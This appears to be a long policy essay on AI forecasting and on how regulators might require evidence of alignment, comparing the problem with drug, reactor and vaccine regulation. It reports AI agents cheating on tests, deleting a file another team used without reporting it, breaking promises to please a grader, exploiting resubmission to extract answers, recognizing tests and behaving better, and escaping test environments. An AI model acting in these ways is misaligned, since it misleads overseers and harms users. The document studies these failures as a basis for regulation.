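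Keeping a model private may not contain it either. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, argued that security at the leading companies is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, someone might steal it or the techniques behind it.

### What METR's time horizon measures

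The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the model's horizon. A 27-hour horizon therefore means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional about 27 hours. The model usually works several times faster.

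*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon had been about one hour.

The doubling time appears to be robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would change the date at which models reach any given task length by only about four months.

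It is much harder to say what a given horizon implies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of task length therefore need not be equal steps in ability. This does not explain away the recent growth in horizons, which has been above 30 minutes.

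The tasks also favor work that a computer can grade. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and train on the results. METR has begun to test judgment as well, by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated some newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

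### Forecasts of different events

Another METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had more effect on forecasts. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data but redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

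Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI will probably do research better in 2027 than the world's best human researchers could without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, unlike the "research intern" OpenAI says it already has, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The 2028 date is a company's goal, not a neutral forecast. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones.

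Christiano's warning is about a different event, an AI takeover. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the risk of one within three years was high, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). A week later he put the risk for the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, expects *superintelligence* (AI much better than people at almost everything) by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

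The slowest forecasts come from a panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of prediction, about a demanding version of artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercial system would have to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

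| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% within a year, "high risk" within three | None stated |
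| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None stated |
| Superforecasters | AGI, as defined above | Median 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
| AI experts | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

The panel's medians look earlier than its members' actual expectations, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Among the cases in which it does arrive, experts put a quarter before the end of 2039 and half before the end of 2050. Multiplying gives rough overall chances:

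by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

But the panel expects large effects well before AGI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to agriculture's or greater, and another 35% that it would be comparable to electricity's. If the industrial revolution ranks somewhere between the two, their answers imply a 35% to 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Their 2050 median for AGI is therefore a poor guide to when they would want evidence of alignment.

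Both groups of forecasters have made mistakes. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%. Three months after that revision, they concluded from the Anthropic study that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

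### Reasons to expect slower progress

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to reading a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work, but it has less effect on the dates. If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 18 months. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

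Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can keep improving itself very quickly with fixed computing power. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of such rapid self-improvement in the next three years at 10–20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, put the chance of such rapid self-improvement above 50%.

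The Anthropic study settles only part of this disagreement. Extra AI labor could not have sped up research much if shortages of computing power had already been limiting it severely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that point but thinks shortages could still appear later, as researchers run out of capacity for experiments. He expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

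Companies or governments could also deliberately slow development, which would give regulators more time before they need the evidence. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Its data suggest that narrow restrictions may delay development only slightly. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in the training it analyzed fell by 59% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop.

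### Three lags and three dates

In the older fields, the written definition of a well-controlled drug trial came 8 years after the mandate, the first full estimate of reactor risk came after 21 years, and the NRC's policy on using such estimates came after 41. If a mandate to prove alignment took effect at the start of 2027 and the same lags applied, the equivalents for alignment would arrive in 2035, 2048 and 2068. The first two dates understate the wait for accepted standards, because a document or study appears before it is accepted.

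For the date of need, 2030 is roughly when Christiano's three years end, and 2047 is the superforecasters' median for AGI. Nobody cited here predicts 2035 in particular, but it lies between the two and is earlier than Erdil's median. The necessary reduction is:

factor = lag ÷ (date of need − 2027)

| Lag and arrival date | Needed by 2030 | Needed by 2035 | Needed by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years, 2035 | 2.7 times shorter | Just in time | 12 years to spare |
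| 21 years, 2048 | 7 times shorter | 2.6 times shorter | 1.05 times shorter |
| 41 years, 2068 | 13.7 times shorter | 5.1 times shorter | 2.05 times shorter |

Counting from the start of 2027, even the fastest accepted standards, which took four years for car emissions and, on the most favorable dates, for aircraft software, would not arrive until 2031, too late for 2030. The written exhaust test took less than a year, which would be soon enough, but it built on years of earlier work. If OpenAI meets its goal for an automated researcher, and that researcher could already do irreversible harm, regulators would have 14 months, and an 8-year lag would have to shrink to about one-seventh of its length.

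The table assumes that AI verification starts from the same point as the older fields did. To meet a 2030 deadline, it would need a head start of five years if the lag is 8 years, or 18 years if the lag is 21. An 18-year head start is hard to believe for a property that still has no accepted measurement.

Small changes in the assumptions matter most when time is short. If the evidence is needed a year before public release, a 2030 release leaves two years instead of three, and the 8-year lag must shrink to a quarter of its length. For a 2047 release, losing a year barely matters. Similarly, if the mandate passed in 2029, the lag would have to shrink to an eighth of its length to meet a need date of 2030, while a need date of 2047 would still leave ten years to spare.

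### A standard for systems that keep changing

Regulators would also be writing the standard for systems that do not exist yet. At METR's current rate, three years bring ten doublings:

36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10

2¹⁰ = 1,024

If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, during the three years spent writing a standard. METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it, and nobody could time a person on a 14-year task in three years. If the horizon doubled every 7.2 months instead, it would still grow 32-fold, to about five months of full-time work.

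These figures should not be taken literally. Over eight years, the same rate would give a horizon of more than a million years of human labor, which has no practical meaning. The trend has to slow or stop being a sensible measure well before then. Extrapolation is most useful for showing that models may change a great deal in three years. It is no guide to what the later models would do or whether they would be aligned.

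Aviation's slow process for updating standards can keep up with aircraft generations 10 or 20 years apart, but AI tests become outdated much faster. METR introduced longer tasks in January 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, already described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that few of its tasks were still hard enough for the best models. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

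Alignment tests have another problem, which METR reported: models typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR was considering highly realistic simulations but did not know whether they would be feasible. Later models might also detect a simulation that today's models do not, so regulators could not assume that a test validated in 2027 would still work in 2030.

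The 1970 definition of a well-controlled trial still made sense for drugs nobody had imagined in 1970, because it described how to make a fair comparison and did not depend on a drug's chemistry. Regulators could try the same approach with AI by specifying how to choose and check tests without fixing the tasks themselves. Unlike a drug, however, a model might detect that it is being tested, and new tasks would not help much if models could recognize all of them as tests.

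### What depends on the timeline

The latest date for a mandate is the date the evidence is needed minus the lag. If the evidence is needed by 2047, an 8-year lag would let legislators wait until 2039. With a 21-year lag they would have had to act by 2026, and with a 41-year lag by 2006. Even with long timelines, waiting is therefore reasonable only if the standard turns out to be fairly easy to write. Long timelines also leave little room for correcting mistakes. Regulators took 23 years to correct drug trials and 26 to correct the car test. For a mandate passed in 2027, the same periods would end in 2050 and 2053, both after 2047.

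The case against waiting for direct proof of alignment is also strong on either view. If that proof takes as long as accepted estimates of reactor risk did, it will arrive two decades too late even on the 2047 timeline, and regulators will need an interim rule.

If the evidence is needed by around 2030, even a standard developed as quickly as the FDA's would arrive five years too late. Regulators would have to rely almost entirely on interim rules, find a much faster way to develop evidence, or delay the AI systems. Someone who is confident that the evidence won't be needed until 2047 doesn't have to accept this conclusion, because regulators would have time to start with evidence about how companies develop their models and improve on it later.

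Few people have good grounds for confidence in either date. Mowshowitz argues that a plan should allow for superintelligence arriving in 2027 but still work if it takes longer. Erdil and Kokotajlo nearly agreed on this, despite their different forecasts. Both thought the chance of an explosion before 2029 was high enough to require a serious plan, although Erdil considered it too early to pause development.

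## Whether a standard for AI alignment could come faster

Nuclear regulators took more than 40 years to accept estimates of accident risk, and few AI forecasts leave that much time. AI researchers have some advantages that reactor engineers lacked. They can test a model thousands of times a day, look inside it while it works and hand much of the research to other AI systems. But they also have a disadvantage, which is that the model may detect that it is being tested.

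### What the standard would have to show

An alignment standard would have to let a regulator conclude from tests that a system will behave well in situations nobody has tested. Every safety test involves some extrapolation, as when a drug is tested on a few thousand patients and then given to millions. But a drug acts on the body the same way in or out of a trial, whereas an AI model may detect a test and behave better because of it, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

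Suppose that a model recognizes a fraction *d* of its tests and behaves well in all of those, and that it misbehaves at a rate *m* whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. Then:

misconduct seen in tests = (1 − *d*) × *m*

A model that recognizes 90% of tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise will show misconduct in 0.5% of test runs, a tenth of its real rate. A model that never recognizes a test and misbehaves 0.5% of the time would get the same score. Running more tests would measure the 0.5% more precisely but wouldn't show which of the two models the testers had. A model that recognized every test would get a perfect score however often it misbehaved elsewhere.

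A standard for alignment therefore needs evidence about why a model behaves well, in addition to how often it does.

### What behavioral tests show

A *behavioral evaluation* puts a model in a situation and records what it does. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

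| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

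Differences this large show that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating, and a regulator could reasonably ask why one company's model cheats in most runs when another's almost never does. Even at the best rate, though, an agent that handled 1,000 tasks like these every day would cheat about eight times a day.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That seems right, but a low cheating score on low-stakes tasks is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well when the stakes are higher, because it may then have more to gain from cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model could still recognize an unfamiliar test as a test.

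Cheating also makes tests of what models can do less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the setup. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, models search for a hidden "flag" within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, among other models, based on 475 runs per model. Most of the models did not admit cheating when asked afterwards.

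Incidents from real use provide a partial check on the tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. Records like this could become the basis for a standard that is checked against real use. So far, they can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents did without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

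### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train advanced models partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it is doing.

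In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. The researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks, which gave the copies false beliefs about what different people wanted. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

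| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and usually dishonest when it believed only the company's leaders wanted it. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence generally grew during training. How the model handled conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

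If a model is told only that the grader likes double quotation marks, it might infer that users like them too, and use them to be helpful. The researchers ruled out this explanation by giving the grader and another party opposite preferences.

The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leaders, respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the measurement. The method also worked on models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one case, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

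This is probably the best evidence so far about why a model behaves well, and unlike most alignment tests, it comes with a known check of its accuracy. It still falls well short of a standard, because it covers a single training run of an older model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents took many attempts to get working. If the method found nothing in a new model, Højmark and colleagues write, nobody would know whether the model was sound or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. A regulator could therefore refuse approval if the method found a problem, but could not grant approval because it found none.

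Newer models may also detect the method. The researchers implant beliefs through training because a model that only reads about a grader's preference may treat it as a test. In one of their examples, the grader's preference conflicted with what users wanted, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code users wanted. The researchers are unsure whether implanted beliefs will keep working on models capable enough to notice them.

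### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, could avoid some of these problems because it does not depend on the model's behavior. One common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a particular concept in the model's internal activity.

Højmark and colleagues describe two results from Anthropic. A monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model distinguished between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training scores fell.

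In principle, a probe like this could estimate *d*, the share of tests that a model recognizes. Researchers would first have to measure the probe's error rate on cases where they know the right answer. They can create some of these cases by telling a model that it is in a test, but they have no independent record of when a model suspects a test without saying so. A probe also detects only the concepts that researchers trained it to find. Even a perfect detector of test awareness would not show what the model would do if it thought no one was watching, though testers could use it to identify which results to distrust.

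### Safety cases and shared errors

A developer could combine all this evidence in a safety case. The most convincing safety cases in 2026 argue that a model is too weak to cause a disaster, or that monitoring and restricted access would contain it if it tried. Neither argument depends on alignment. Both resemble the early case for reactors, which relied on remote sites and containment buildings. They are also easier to test than alignment, since a company can have people or other models attack its safeguards. But the first argument fails once models are capable enough, and the second gets harder to make as they improve.

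A safety case for alignment would need to combine many indirect signs. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that it could go badly wrong even if every sign were individually sound. Suppose ten studies each find that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is:

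0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

If all ten rely on the same theory of how models form their goals, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false in a way that invalidates them all, then the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 20. Reactor analysts mistakenly treated two pumps as independent when one maintenance error could disable both. They eventually learned to estimate such shared failures from the records of working plants. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI point out that alignment researchers may not get a comparable chance to learn, because an overconfident safety case could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

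That argument is strongest for future systems that could do irreversible harm. Today's agents fail often, and people usually recover, so researchers can learn from those failures now. But the lessons may not apply to much more capable models.

### A head start from existing research

The most modest reason to expect a shorter lag is that some of the work is already done. Researchers have public benchmarks for common failures such as deception, flattery and cheating, and automated tools that test a model over many turns of conversation to draw out bad behavior. Regulators carrying out an alignment law passed in 2027 would start with far more than the AEC had in 1954.

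Setting a standard for how AI systems behave on specified tasks is closer to setting one for car exhaust in 1970. AI systems often cheat on such tasks, and the cheating is easy to provoke and fairly easy to recognize, so a government could quickly turn existing tests into a written standard. That standard would have the same weakness as the first exhaust test, because it would measure behavior only under the conditions its designers chose.

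Alignment itself looks more like reactor safety in 1953, when GE had the right basic idea but no realistic numbers. Alignment researchers also have promising ideas but no agreed way to turn them into a probability. Their methods may also become less useful as models change, which was less of a problem for people studying valves and pumps. A fair guess is that existing research provides a head start of several years toward a standard based on substitute evidence, but little or none toward proof of alignment.

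### AI doing the research

A more ambitious hope is that AI systems will do the missing research themselves. Recent experiments show they can do some of it very cheaply.

At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score measures how much of the gap between the two models a method closes:

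score = (trained model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model could reach 80% when trained on correct answers but reaches 75% with the new method, the method has gained 15 of a possible 20 points and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

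The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose. This revealed the correct answers to the questions they were least sure of.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied similar agents to ten specific failures. For each one, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on small models against three to five benchmarks. The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on only one benchmark, because it used a geometric mean. A method that closed 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would have an ordinary average of 41%, but its geometric mean would be only 9%:

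√(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements mostly held up in long automated interviews. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on benchmarks the agents had never seen. After an average of about six hours, the agents' methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had made proposals for. The comparison favored the agents, because their best score came from about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. A more realistic trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

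These results make it plausible that AI will soon speed up the correction of known failures. In both experiments, people chose the scores and the agents looked for models that would score better. But a regulator needs a standard of evidence that establishes whether such scores measure what they are meant to measure, much as controlled trials establish whether new drugs work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work toward when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

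People still seem to matter more in designing the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that human researchers were pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving their agents human ideas to start from. These findings are compatible because Chen's agents already had benchmarks and only needed ways to score better on them. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents were not good enough at locating where another agent had cheated, a skill automated checking would require.

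When AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck is likely to move to later stages such as testing and checking. In alignment research, Wen and colleagues already see it moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Other sciences may face the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

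A hypothetical ten-year research program shows what this does to the lag. Suppose that six years go to developing ideas and running experiments and four to checking the results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the total is:

6 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.6 years

Even if experiments took no time, the process would still take four years. To meet a 2030 deadline, AI would have to speed up the checking too, and someone would then have to decide whether to trust AI to do the checking.

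Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. But the agents, the monitor that approved their methods and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the count would leave out any cheating that all three failed to recognize. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes would go undetected even if no model intended to deceive anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. Models that share training data will also tend to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more research than anyone can read.

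These problems have partial remedies. A regulator could require checks by another developer's model, although many models learn from similar data and may miss the same errors. It could also plant known errors in a body of research and count how many the AI reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues propose exercises of this kind, which would give regulators an error rate for the reviewers, at least for errors that people know how to plant.

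### Urgency and money: the Covid-19 vaccines

Governments can gather evidence very quickly when they need to. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020. In June the FDA told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, with the lower end of the statistical range above 30%. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July, randomly assigning about 43,000 people to receive the vaccine or a placebo. By November, 170 participants had caught the disease after a full course, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were about the same size, so:

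effectiveness = 1 − 8 ÷ 162 = 95%

The FDA authorized emergency use on 11 December, less than five months after the trial began.

Money helped a great deal. Governments ordered doses and paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies ran stages of development at the same time instead of in sequence. Scientists had also spent years studying related viruses and the technology behind the vaccine. But the FDA also already had a way to judge the result, using random assignment, placebos and a clear outcome to count, and it needed only months to decide how effective a vaccine had to be. Data came in quickly because so many people were catching the disease. With a tenth as many infections, the same trial would have taken roughly ten times as long.

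Even this trial could not reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, a group of about 21,000 vaccinated people will probably contain no cases. Doctors linked a rare clotting disorder to Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine only after millions of Americans had received it. Regulators could then restrict the vaccine and warn doctors, but they may not be able to correct a comparable mistake about a highly capable AI system.

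The closest AI equivalent to the vaccine trial is a test of conduct on specified tasks. Testers can already count how often agents cheat, so an urgent, well-funded program could plausibly produce an agreed procedure and passing score within a year or two. Money would help less in determining how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved, because nobody has agreed on what to count, though it could pay for many groups to try different methods at once. Money and staff helped the first full study of reactor risk, but its analysts already had fault trees to work with.

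### Machine-checked proof

A proof would remove the need for testing and for trust in the proof's author. In a *machine-checked proof*, every step is written in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. The proof covers every case in the theorem, including those nobody has tried. The checker would reject a false proof no matter who wrote it, even if it came from a misaligned model.

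Such proofs used to take a lot of work. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. AI systems can now write difficult proofs much faster, so the labor required is becoming less of an obstacle.

Alignment is hard to prove because the theorem is hard to state. Engineers can state precisely that a program never writes to files outside a certain folder, but to state that an agent does what its user intends, they would need a formal definition of the user's intentions in every situation the agent might meet. People often don't know their own intentions that precisely. The agent that cleared space in shared storage was probably following its literal instruction.

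A standard could replace intention with a list of rules, such as never deleting a file that another team is using. A proof that an agent follows the rules would be valuable, but it would not rule out harm that the rules don't cover. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, similarly, the flight software did what its requirements specified. A trained model is also harder to reason about than ordinary code, because nobody wrote it from a specification and its behavior depends on billions of numbers. Existing proofs about such systems mostly concern narrow properties, for instance that small changes to an image will not change how a model classifies it.

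Proof has a more immediate use in the ordinary software around a model. It could show that a test environment has no route to the internet, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Such a proof would be useful after the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, but it would support only a claim about containment and would not prove that the model is aligned.

### Whether the law should come first

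Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if legislators wait for better methods before requiring anything, the delay may prevent the evidence from appearing. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They write that ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

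They propose 15 such rules. Companies would have to register advanced models, assess the models' risks, let outsiders assess those risks too, report incidents, and document how they would shut a model down. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 rules as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

Casper and colleagues' best argument concerns records that companies have reason not to keep. Lawyers commonly advise engineers against describing dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Without a legal duty to keep such records, a company that looks for problems can end up worse off than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that careless work would have consequences. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for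 years by demanding more proof. That history is a reason to be suspicious of similar demands from AI companies, although it doesn't show that any particular demand is wrong.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the risk of some unnecessary paperwork as practically negligible. Guha and colleagues, who examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI, were more worried about whether governments could make these measures work. A registry does little good if officials lack the expertise to interpret it. Auditors without an agreed method may approve whatever a company shows them, and the public may then trust a model too much.

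An early mandate can also fix a poor measure in place for decades, as happened with the EPA's first driving test. If a law in 2027 defined alignment as a low score on certain benchmarks, developers would train models to get low scores on them. Chen and colleagues have shown that agents can do this quickly. They also found that improvements from training against a single benchmark did not carry over elsewhere, so a law that named only one would be especially risky.

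Carpenter and Ezell have a related concern that approval regulation fits advanced AI poorly for now, because regulators would struggle to define the product and describe its possible harms, and because responsibility is spread among many companies. They suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. That advice is compatible with most of Casper's list, which requires companies to disclose evidence without setting a passing score. The disagreement is over whether companies should have to prove alignment before selling a system, even though no one can yet supply that proof.

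The history of drug regulation suggests that process rules would not be enough, either. AI companies could fill their reports with flattering test results, much as drug companies sent the FDA testimonials before 1962. Process rules make existing evidence visible, but someone still has to develop stronger methods.

### Research funding and provisional licences

Governments could pay for those methods directly. Public money paid for the streptomycin trial and the development of the fault tree without any mandate to prove that a product was safe or effective. Funding can start immediately, support several competing approaches and go to people who don't work for the companies they study. It also doesn't commit a regulator to a measure that might later turn out to be misleading.

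Funding alone has two weaknesses. First, outside researchers need access to the strongest models, including those that companies use only internally, and a company can refuse or restrict it. A process rule requiring access would help. Second, companies have little reason to adopt an inconvenient method once somebody has found it. Similarly, many medical researchers were still running uncontrolled trials years after the MRC had published a better method.

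A *provisional licence* would give companies a reason to collect evidence. The regulator would let a company use a model for a limited period under set conditions, such as close monitoring and restricted access to other computers. The company would have to collect specified evidence in that period or lose the licence. The FDA's accelerated approval works similarly. A provisional licence has an advantage over funding because the company's revenue depends on the results. It also produces data from real use, which laboratory research cannot supply.

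But accelerated approval depends on earlier research into what a laboratory measurement predicts for patients. Nobody has followed enough AI systems from test to serious failure to know which alignment scores predict good behaviour. A provisional licence would therefore have to rely on containment at first and treat the alignment tests as experimental. It would also need a firm expiry date, because regulators find it hard to withdraw a widely used product, as the FDA learned after 1962 with drugs already on the market.

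The two approaches work best together, with public money paying for new tests and licences requiring companies to try them. A regulator could change the tests at each renewal, so that companies would not have time to build their models around any one of them. This would be a sensible way to learn from systems whose failures people can survive, but it would not be safe for a system whose first failure could do irreversible harm, because the evidence might come only from that failure. If such a system could be neither contained nor proved to be aligned, the regulator's only safe choice would be to refuse the licence, for internal use as well as for sale.
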